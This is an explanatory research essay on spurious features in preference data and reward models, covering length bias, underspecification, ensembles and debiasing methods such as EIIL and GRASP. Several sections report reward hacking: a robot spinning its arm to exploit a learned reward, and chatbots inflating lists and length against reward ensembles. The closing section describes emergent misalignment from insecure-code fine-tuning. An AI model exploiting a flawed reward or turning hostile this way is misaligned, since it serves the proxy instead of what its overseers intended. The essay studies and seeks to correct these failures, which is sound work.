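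In preference data, the features come before the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment given to an annotator, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. Suppose X1 records which answer is more correct and X2 records which is longer. Then neither of the processes in *ZIN* is possible, because each makes one of these features a consequence of the choice.

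This makes labels much more informative. Suppose that correctness and length are the only qualities that could affect the choice, that every combination of them occurs, and that nobody filtered the data afterwards. If the choice still depends on length among pairs with the same value for correctness, annotators must be responding to length.

If the four probabilities from *ZIN* are read as preference data, the more correct answer wins with probability 0.6375/(0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.944 when it is also longer, and with probability 0.1125/(0.1125 + 0.2125) = 0.346 when it is shorter. With features and choices again coded as +1 and −1, the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces both figures if the weight on correctness is ln 3 = 1.10 and the weight on length is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Under the assumptions above, the only explanation is that annotators respond to both features, and more strongly to length.

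With labels, the earlier case of annotators who ignore length also becomes easy to recognize, because they prefer the more correct answer equally often whether it is longer or shorter. So we can use labels to detect that a feature is spurious in the causal sense, which we could not do with unlabelled answers.

Filtering can remove this advantage. Suppose annotators ignore length and choose the more correct answer 75% of the time, and correct answers are no longer than incorrect ones. A curator then keeps every pair where the longer answer won and discards about 82% of the pairs where the shorter one won. The remaining pairs have exactly the distribution in *ZIN*, and a reward model fitted to them would give length a weight of 1.73. Few curators would filter this heavily on purpose, but any filter that depends on both length and the annotator's choice has a similar but smaller effect.

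### Length or thoroughness

The assumption that correctness and length are the only qualities that matter is much harder to defend. The following example is the author's own and uses the numbers in *ZIN*.

Consider two accounts of the same annotators. Both give correctness a weight of 1.10. According to the first, annotators also react to length, with a weight of 1.73. According to the second, they do not care about length but do value thoroughness, again with a weight of 1.73. Nobody recorded thoroughness, and in every pair in the dataset the more thorough answer happens to be the longer one. If X3 records which answer is more thorough, the accounts are:

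- Length: P(Y = +1) = σ(1.10·X1 + 1.73·X2)
- Thoroughness: P(Y = +1) = σ(1.10·X1 + 1.73·X3)

Because X3 = X2 in every recorded pair, the two accounts are observationally equivalent. Under the causal definition, length is genuine if the first account is true and spurious if the second is. The accounts make different predictions only for pairs absent from the data, such as one in which someone has padded the shorter, more correct answer with empty words until it is the longer one.

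| Pair | Chance that the more correct answer wins, if annotators react to length | The same, if they react to thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| It is also longer | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| It is shorter | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| It was shorter, and someone padded it | 0.944 | 0.346 |

When correctness and length coincide perfectly, a table of the two shows that some combinations are missing. The problem is harder to see in this example because all four combinations of the recorded features occur. Both weights can be estimated as precisely as one likes, but it remains unknown whether the second weight is due to length.

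Length and thoroughness do not have to coincide perfectly. Suppose that the more thorough answer is the longer one in 95% of pairs, regardless of which is more correct. Annotators who ignore length but give correctness a weight of about 1.50 and thoroughness about 2.28 would produce the same two winning rates, 0.944 and 0.346. If several people judged each pair, pairs with the same recorded features would have different winning rates. That would suggest that something unrecorded matters, but not what it is.

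Errors in measuring correctness cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, annotators follow correctness alone (a = 2, b = 0), and the more correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs. If the record of which answer is more correct is wrong 10% of the time, the answer recorded as more correct wins 86% of the time when it is longer but only 65% of the time when it is shorter. Length appears to influence the choice because it helps to predict where the record is wrong. Correctness is much harder to measure than length, so real estimates of length bias probably contain some of this error.

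Preference labels give better evidence that a feature is spurious than that it matters. If length does not help predict the labels once the recorded features are known, it is probably spurious, although raters' liking for thoroughness could in principle exactly cancel their dislike of length. If length does help, the cause could be length itself or any unrecorded feature that correlates with it.

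### Does having the full text help?

Thoroughness is arguably not missing from the data, since the dataset contains every answer in full. In the 95% version of the example, a model that could recognise thoroughness in the text would learn from the 5% of pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough. This ability would not be enough if the longer answer were more thorough in every pair. A reward model would then have to predict how annotators would judge padded answers without relevant examples, and a chatbot trained to earn high scores may well produce such answers.

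The effect of length is also hard to isolate because two answers that differ in length must also differ in their text. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) analyses this problem for text features in general. Suppose a numerical summary of a text predicts whether the text has some feature, with an error rate of R. The paper proves that at most R/α of texts have a predicted probability between α and 1 − α. If the error rate is 1%, at most 10% of texts have a predicted probability between 10% and 90%, and the rest have few counterparts that differ in the feature. An answer's text determines exactly whether it exceeds a given length, so a complete summary of the text leaves no counterparts to compare.

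Their remedy is to hide the words that define the feature before summarising the text. For sentiment, one could remove words like "loved" and "hated", and the remaining words might show whether the review is about a book or a film. This works when a known list of words carries the feature. It is hard to see how to apply it to length, because every word contributes to length.

Assigning answers to annotators at random does not solve the problem either. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that even in a randomised experiment, an unmeasured quality of the texts can cause an effect that researchers attribute to the measured one. Randomisation ensures that the people who read long answers resemble those who read short ones, but the answers themselves may still differ in ways other than length. To attribute the effect to the measured quality, researchers must assume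 that the unmeasured qualities either have no effect or are unrelated to the measured one. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66% had designs open to this confusion.

### How closely length and thoroughness go together

The example matters mainly if long answers are rarely superficial and short ones rarely thorough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect this, and use completeness and conciseness to illustrate features that rarely occur together. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing length bias, notes that people often favour detailed answers and that these tend to be longer. It leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

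It is hard to say how strong the link is in ordinary preference data, because one must first decide how to measure thoroughness. Agreement among annotators would not show which of the two they respond to. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*, a study of ways to judge legal work, that people who agree may be relying on surface cues only loosely related to quality.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated on a scale from 1 to 100. The participants had first said how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. Among answers to the same prompt, features the researchers had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of those qualities. People whose written comments asked for shorter answers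 gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. This pattern could arise because people react to length itself or because they want thoroughness, since the researchers put requests for longer answers and requests for more detailed answers in the same category.

Some judges do respond to length alone. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that a small language model acting as the judge markedly preferred answers lengthened by copying and pasting. Larger models showed less of this bias, and it is not obvious whether human annotators are more like the small model or the larger ones.

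Both accounts can also be partly true, since any split of the 1.73 between length and thoroughness fits the example data equally well. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that preference data do not fully identify which features directly affect the true reward, and that measuring a feature's direct effect would require interventions or strong assumptions that such data do not justify. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) likewise describes the unbiased factors behind a reward as generally unidentifiable without further assumptions or an observable stand-in for the spurious factors.

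### What more data would change

Perhaps certainty is too much to ask, and a large enough dataset would at least make one account more probable than the other. Bayes' rule shows that it would not. Let L be the account on which annotators react to length, T the account on which they react to thoroughness, and D a dataset of n pairs with features xᵢ and choices yᵢ. Then:

P(L | D)/P(T | D) = P(L)/P(T) × ∏ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, L)/P(yᵢ | xᵢ, T)

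Both accounts assign the same probability to each recorded choice, so every factor in the product of likelihood ratios equals 1. If one person starts out thinking L is three times as likely as T and another thinks the opposite, both will still hold those views after updating correctly on the same million pairs.

By contrast, the same data quickly rule out accounts that make different predictions. Suppose that, under a third account, annotators respond only to correctness and choose the more correct answer 75% of the time. If L or T is true, each pair raises the natural logarithm of the odds against this third account by 0.21 on average, so 100 pairs typically multiply those odds by about a billion.

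The argument needs a qualification if the weights are unknown, as they would be in practice. Someone might believe that people who value thoroughness tend to value it a lot, while people who react to length tend to react only slightly. Learning that the weight is 1.73 would then favour thoroughness. If that person's prior density at 1.73 is twice as high under T as under L, the odds of T over L double. Once the weight is known precisely, further pairs don't change the odds. The shift comes entirely from prior beliefs about how large each kind of weight is likely to be.

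A reward model has no explicit prior, but its inductive bias plays a similar role. If the training data contain no padded answers, how the reward model scores them depends on which solutions the model and the training method favour. Length is easier to compute from text than thoroughness, so this bias may favour length.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in reward models for simulated robots. As the number of preference pairs rose from 200 to 2,000, standard methods improved slightly and then levelled off. The paper attributes this to the additional pairs reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features. The result fits the Bayesian argument, but a plateau could have other causes, and results from at most 2,000 pairs are weak evidence of what would happen with unlimited data.

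## Does accuracy on held-out preferences show that a reward model learned the right features?

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out preferences, which are pairs of answers from the same dataset that they set aside before training. A high score shows that the reward model predicts choices well on pairs like those it was trained on. It does not show which features the reward model uses, because reward models that use different features can get the same score. Those reward models score other kinds of answers differently, and a chatbot trained to earn high rewards tends to produce such answers.

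### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when the predictors behave differently on other kinds of data, because the held-out test gives no reason to prefer any of them and the procedure returns an arbitrary one.

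Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. If S of N people are still susceptible, the number infected, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But in the first case 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only about 5%. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, models that fitted the same early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Which prediction came out depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

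They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

A similar test with text is more relevant to spurious features. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed much more in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a model's gender association for each profession and the share of women in that profession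 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that every accurate model would share. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model that predicted the labels as well as possible would have used them, whatever its random seed.

### When the more correct answer is always longer

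In the earlier example, annotators follow correctness alone, but the more correct answer is also the longer one in every pair, so any weights on correctness and length that add up to 2 fit the data. The held-out pairs differ in correctness and length by the same amounts as the training pairs. A reward model that relies on length therefore predicts 88% of held-out choices correctly, just like one that relies on correctness.

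If the developers train the reward model by gradient descent, the usual method, the final weights depend on the starting weights. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that improves the fit. Since the two features are equal in every pair, each step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum a + b, which determines held-out accuracy, moves towards 2. The difference a − b, which determines how the reward model ranks a short, correct answer against a long, incorrect one, stays where it started. If both weights start at zero, they both end at 1, and the reward model rates those two answers as equally good.

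The result also depends on the units used to record each feature. If someone records length as +2 or −2 instead of +1 or −1, the same training gives correctness an effect of 0.4 and length an effect of 1.6. The reward model then prefers the long, incorrect answer, although neither the annotators nor the answers have changed. A neural network may similarly favor a feature that is easy to read off the text, though networks are too complicated for this calculation to prove it.

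Even if we knew that annotators care only about correctness, the training data would not determine how the reward model scores the missing pairs. In the earlier example about length and thoroughness, by contrast, the data determined the weights on correctness and length, whatever the seed, and left open only why length mattered. Retraining with different seeds may therefore expose missing pairs, but it cannot show that length is a proxy for thoroughness.

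Including a few of the missing pairs doesn't help much if developers look only at overall accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is shorter in 1% of pairs. The reward model that relies on correctness then scores 88.1%, and the one that relies on length scores 87.3%. With 2,000 test pairs, that gap is about one standard error. Developers could tell the two reward models apart by scoring the 20 unusual pairs separately, since the first would get about 18 right and the second about 2. But they would have to suspect length before they could pick out those pairs.

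### Reward models that match on the test and then diverge

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the retraining experiment on reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text, and fine-tuned each version five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes.

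The 25 reward models hardly differed in accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 71.4% for comparing summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for comparing a chatbot's answers (standard deviation 0.6 points). The researchers then had a language model write several summaries of each post and let each reward model choose the best. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose the same summary.

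| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Some of this decline is unavoidable because a larger set contains more near-ties, where small differences in score can change the winner. The effect of the pretraining seed is more informative because the reward models in both columns learned from the same preferences. The reward models also disagreed more after the researchers trained a language model against one of them, especially when they let the language model move far from its starting point.

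These experiments show that the scores differ, but they do not show that some reward models used the right features and others the wrong ones, because that requires knowing the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) wrote down the true reward for simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 52,326 preferences from it, trained a small neural network to predict them, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. The network received all the information it needed to work out the true reward.

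| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the optimisation. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. Removing such irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved the robot's performance.

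The failure in the feeding task was subtler. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two agree in front of the face, but behind the head the signed difference is negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves away. The feature was genuine, but the network extended it wrongly to positions that were rare in its training data. Even a correct list of genuine and spurious features would not have revealed this error.

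Better test accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour either. When Tien and colleagues added certain kinds of noise to the preferences, test accuracy stayed the same or rose, but the robots did far worse. The tasks are simple and the preferences artificial, so the success rates are weak evidence about chatbots. But the results show that a reward model can be well above 90% accurate and still have learned a badly wrong reward.

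### Does the problem persist in newer reward models?

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's scores still depend on the language model it was built from. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom.

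Developers had trained many of these models differently, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preferences and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In other runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but overcoming it seemed to require roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

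One-word answers are an unusual test, and nobody can say which of the two values should be rewarded. But the result fits the toy calculation well. Where the preferences provide little information, the reward model's starting point determines the outcome, and more data helps to the extent that it supplies the missing information. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model. The effect was statistically significant and remained after separating the reward models by training data.

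Random variation also persists. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 pairs and found that they disagreed substantially about how much better one answer was than another. The models were separate final layers trained together on one shared, frozen language model, so they apparently differed only in their starting weights. They trained for only half a pass through the data, so longer training might have removed some of the disagreement. But sharing a language model also excluded the variation between pretraining runs that mattered so much in the T5 experiment.

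According to *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), if the reward is underspecified, the behaviour that gets rewarded depends on the training data and the chatbot's own inductive biases.

### Which rewards can comparisons never tell apart?

Some of the ambiguity that comparisons leave about the reward function is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) determine exactly which reward functions produce the same data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. They call a reward partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

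They consider tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. A reward R(s, a, s′) is attached to each step from a situation s to a situation s′ by an action a. The value of a whole sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If people compare sequences according to the Bradley–Terry formula, then:

- Comparisons of all possible sequences, including fragments that begin anywhere, determine the reward of every step except impossible ones.
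- Comparisons of complete sequences from the starting situations leave two further things open: the rewards of steps that nobody can reach from the start, and a change called potential shaping.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 in one situation along the way and 0 elsewhere. The step into that situation gains 9 and the step out of it loses 10. Because the loss comes one step later, it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the gain. In general, everything cancels except −Φ at the start. If Φ has the same value k in every starting situation, all complete sequences lose k, so comparisons between them don't change. Every policy, meaning every way of choosing actions, also loses k on average, so the best policy remains the best. Unreachable steps are harmless because no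 policy can take them.

Perfectly consistent choices would reveal less than noisy ones. If a person always chooses the better sequence, the data show only how the sequences rank. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, the data also show how far apart their rewards are, because an 88% preference implies a larger difference than a 73% preference. These sizes matter when actions have uncertain results. Three outcomes with rewards 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as three with rewards 0, 2 and 3, but an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1.5, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. This advantage of noisy choices depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and real annotators' choices may not fit it.

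The ambiguity between correctness and length is not one of these harmless ones. The theorems assume that people compare everything that is possible, and they leave open only steps that no policy could take. But a chatbot can write a long, incorrect answer even if no annotator ever compared one with a short, correct answer. Skalse and colleagues consider a similar case, in which developers learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. If the situations that can arise in the two environments are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning method.

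### What ensembles can detect

If retraining exposes gaps in the data, developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and be cautious wherever they disagree. The ensemble might score an answer by the average reward, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of answers that divide the models. Each model can harmlessly add its own constant c(x) to the rewards for all answers to a prompt x, but these constants would make medians across the ensemble meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

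Their ensembles of five did help. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, a single model's pick beat a summary from the original language model 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. But the ensembles also did better when the judge was a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences.

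Banerjee and colleagues penalised a language model during training for moving towards answers on which their ten reward models disagreed. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the penalty and 80 times without it. A larger reward model scored 29% of the runs without the penalty as worse than the original model, compared with 5% of the runs with it. The average reward was about the same in both groups.

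Neither method can correct an error that all the members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Three of the five members produced the same result when used alone. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the annotators do not appear to have favored them. Summaries became twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that ensembles and reward models made by averaging weights still have blind spots that a chatbot can exploit.

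In the toy calculation, suppose length is recorded in the larger units and five reward models start with slightly different weights close to zero. All five end up with effects near 0.4 for correctness and 1.6 for length, so they all score a long, incorrect answer above a short, correct one, although the data contain no such pair. Their scores agree because the models share a training method and a way of representing length.

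Agreement among reward models is evidence that length is genuine only if it is more likely when length is genuine than when it is spurious. In the example of length and thoroughness, the data are the same in both cases, so well-trained reward models give length a weight of 1.73 in both, and their agreement doesn't change the odds. Disagreement is more useful because it can reveal a question the data don't settle and suggest which pairs to collect next, but it doesn't show which feature is spurious. Reward models trained only on pairs where the more correct answer is longer would disagree equally about short, correct answers whether the annotators had followed correctness or length.

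Building the ensemble members from different language models, such as Llama and Gemma, should expose more of the gaps than changing the seed. It would not help with a feature that the preferences favour, because every member learns from them.

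## How do methods that claim to need no side information succeed?

Several methods find spurious features without environments, group labels or a statement of intent, and some come with proofs. Each one assumes something about spurious features, for instance that a network learns them first. This assumption can substitute for side information if it is true, but otherwise the method may discard the feature people wanted. These methods are consistent with the impossibility theorems, which concern methods that must work however the data arose.

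### Assuming that networks learn the spurious feature first

EIIL, the method introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, constructs its own environments:

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the reference model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them.
3. Treat the groups as environments, and look for features that predict the label in the same way in both.

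In the coloured digits example, colour matches the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. The paper proves that if the reference model uses colour alone, the difference is largest when the images are split by whether colour matches the label. Colour is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so step 3 rejects it. Step 3 keeps shape, which is right 75% of the time in both groups.

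The proof assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature, but the procedure doesn't ensure this. The researchers tested the assumption by varying how often shape matched the label. EIIL did at least as well as a method with true environment labels when shape matched less than 80% of the time. It failed when shape matched more than 90% of the time, because the reference model then learned shape and EIIL treated shape as spurious. When the researchers programmed the reference model to use colour, the actual spurious feature, EIIL worked at every setting. EIIL therefore needs information about which feature is spurious, and ordinary training provides it only when the spurious feature is the better predictor.

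On more realistic data, the assumption often holds well enough. In Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately) from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that used group labels. On a large set of online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy in detecting toxicity from 61.6% to 67.0%, but here the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings.

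Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that EIIL's split can also fail when there are two spurious features. Suppose one matches the label 90% of the time and the other 80%, and they are independent given the label. EIIL splits the data according to the stronger feature. The weaker one still matches the label 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks genuine and the final model uses it. A reward model corrected for length bias in this way could remain biased towards formatting.

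Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, make a similar assumption about speed of learning. They train two networks at once. The loss for the first is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each example's influence by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 gets three times the multiplier of one with p = 0.1, so the network concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

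W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

where both losses are the usual −ln p. If the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.13 when the first network gives it 0.9, and 0.77 when the first gives it 0.1. The second network therefore learns mostly from the first one's failures.

These methods assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. Nam and colleagues support this assumption with an experiment rather than a proof. They gave each of ten digits a typical colour, which it had in 99% of training images, and tested on images where digit and colour were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50%, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour scored almost 100% with either training set. The correlation therefore greatly reduced accuracy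 only when the unwanted feature was the easier one to learn.

When 99.5% of the training images showed digits in their typical colour, Nam and colleagues' method raised accuracy at recognising digits from 35% to 63%, slightly above a method that used colour labels. In photographs of faces, it raised accuracy at recognising hair colour from 53% to 81% for people whose hair colour was unusual for their gender in that dataset. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they still use human knowledge of a "yes/no type", because someone must judge whether the bias in the dataset behaves as they assume.

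Methods that focus a second network on the first network's errors will sometimes fail for reward models. Suppose a company wants short answers and annotators prefer them. Length is easy to detect, so the first network would learn to prefer short answers, and the second would concentrate on pairs where the longer answer won. Noisy annotations are also a problem. If annotators follow correctness alone (a = 2, b = 0), a first network that learned correctness would fail on the 12% of pairs where annotators picked the less correct answer. Counting those pairs 7.4 times as heavily as the rest would reduce the learned weight on correctness to zero.

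Preference data also break EIIL's reasoning in a less obvious way, as the author's own calculation shows. Suppose again that annotators ignore length and that the more correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs. With the ideal reference model, which uses length alone, EIIL puts the pairs where the longer answer won in one group and the pairs where the shorter answer won in the other. The more correct answer wins 97% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second, so correctness looks unstable as well. No informative combination of length and correctness predicts the choice in the same way in both groups.

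With coloured digits, shape and colour are related only through the label, so sorting images by whether colour matches the label does not disturb shape. Correctness and length, however, are related before anyone makes a choice, and sorting by the choice distorts both. Chen, Xiong and colleagues limit their analysis to spurious features caused by the label. They cite an earlier result that invariance alone cannot deal with a spurious feature that shares a hidden cause with the genuine one, as length usually does.

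### Assuming independence or a consistent order

Other methods avoid assumptions about what a network learns first. *SAFE*, by Mishra and Liu, gives sufficient conditions for identifying stable features directly, without guessing environments. These conditions must exclude at least one of the two processes in the counterexample by Lin and colleagues. Mishra and Liu also report that methods that infer environments are highly sensitive to their settings and to how researchers choose among trained models.

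*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) states the conditions under which its method, TIVA, succeeds. TIVA looks for parts of the input that are independent of the label and uses them to split the data. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal diagram implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a feature independent of the label cannot be an effect of it, and anything that is not an effect of the label gives no further information about it once the label's direct causes are known. Splitting the data by such a feature therefore does not change the relation between genuine features and the label. The theorem also requires that some such split changes the relation between each spurious feature and the label.

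Unlike independence from the label, faithfulness is not easy to check. In the counterexample, whether the two features agree is independent of the label. If the data is split by agreement, X1 matches the label 94% of the time in one group and 35% in the other, even if X1 is the cause. Faithfulness excludes this split because, when X1 is the cause, X2 is an effect of the label and agreement depends on X2. But someone who has only the data sees that agreement passes the independence test.

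GALA, a method by Chen, Bian and colleagues for graphs such as molecules, relies on the assumption described earlier that the same part of each graph is the better predictor in every environment. This excludes ties like the one in their example, where the spurious part matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which averages to the genuine part's 80%. GALA also assumes that the spurious part's relation to the label varies.

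The procedure first trains an assistant model in the ordinary way and sorts the graphs by whether its predictions are right. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two groups. The assistant does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, because it sorts identical data in the same way. The theorem that guarantees success also requires that the researcher know the size of the genuine part, and that the spurious parts in the two groups share no information once the label is known. In effect, the method needs the assistant's mistakes to reveal where the spurious correlation fails.

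On synthetic graphs where the genuine part had a correlation strength of 0.7 and the spurious part 0.9, GALA scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training and 78.4% for a model trained without the spurious correlation. It also did well on two datasets where the genuine part was the stronger predictor. No two of the four synthetic datasets had the same pooled data with the genuine and spurious parts' roles reversed, so the experiment did not test the case that the impossibility theorem covers.

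Chen, Bian and colleagues also show how a wrong guess can reinforce itself. Some methods create new environments by combining the supposedly genuine part of one graph with the supposedly spurious part of another and keeping the first graph's label. Suppose the genuine part matches the label 75% of the time, the spurious part matches it 85% of the time, and the method confuses the two. In the new graphs, the spurious part still matches the label 85% of the time but the genuine part matches it only 50% of the time, which makes the mistake look correct.

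### GRASP: assuming that the spurious factor is coherent and surprising

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the spurious factor in a model's weights instead of its predictions. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to the prompt used to generate the training code, which asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example carries both the task and a malicious persona.

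Their method, GRASP, applies to fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps each of the model's weight matrices fixed and learns a correction ΔW to it. The correction is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients from all N training examples, where a gradient is the change to the weights that one example calls for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suppose that each gradient is the sum of a spurious part and a task part, and make three assumptions:

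- Coherence: the spurious part always has the same form, αᵢ·u_S·v_Sᵀ. It responds to one direction v_S in the layer's input and pushes the output in one direction u_S. Only its strength αᵢ, which is positive and averages ᾱ, varies between examples.
- Task complexity: the task part has an average μ, spread about evenly over r separate directions, plus random noise of size τ. Insecure code, for example, includes several unrelated kinds of vulnerability.
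- Surprise: ᾱ is much larger than the size of μ, written ‖μ‖, and than τ/√N. The reasoning is that the pretrained model did not expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the association requires large changes.

The method then takes the top singular vectors of ΔW, u₁ and v₁, which are the output and input directions of its strongest single component. Theorem 1 bounds how closely they match the spurious directions:

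|u₁ᵀu_S| · |v₁ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 is a perfect match. If the spurious part is five times as large as the average task part and the task has 16 directions, the middle term is 2/(5 × 4) = 0.1, so with plenty of data the match is at least 0.9. If the spurious part is only half as large as the average task part, the bound falls to 0 and guarantees nothing, and more data doesn't help because it shrinks only the last term.

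The proof sets a lower and an upper limit on the strength of ΔW's strongest component. This strength is at least that of ΔW along u_S and v_S, which is about N·ᾱ minus what the task cancels. It is at most N·ᾱ times the match, plus what the task adds. The task can cancel or add at most N‖μ‖/√r, because it is spread over r directions. Combining the two limits and dividing by N·ᾱ gives the bound, apart from the noise.

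GRASP next discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the pretrained one. At each step, it subtracts from the gradient g its component along the directions it found:

g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁)·u₁v₁ᵀ

If u₁ and v₁ both pointed along the first axis, this step would set the top-left entry of g to zero and leave the others unchanged. The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the factor but can barely learn to rely on it more. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the step removes nearly all of the spurious part and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the average task part.

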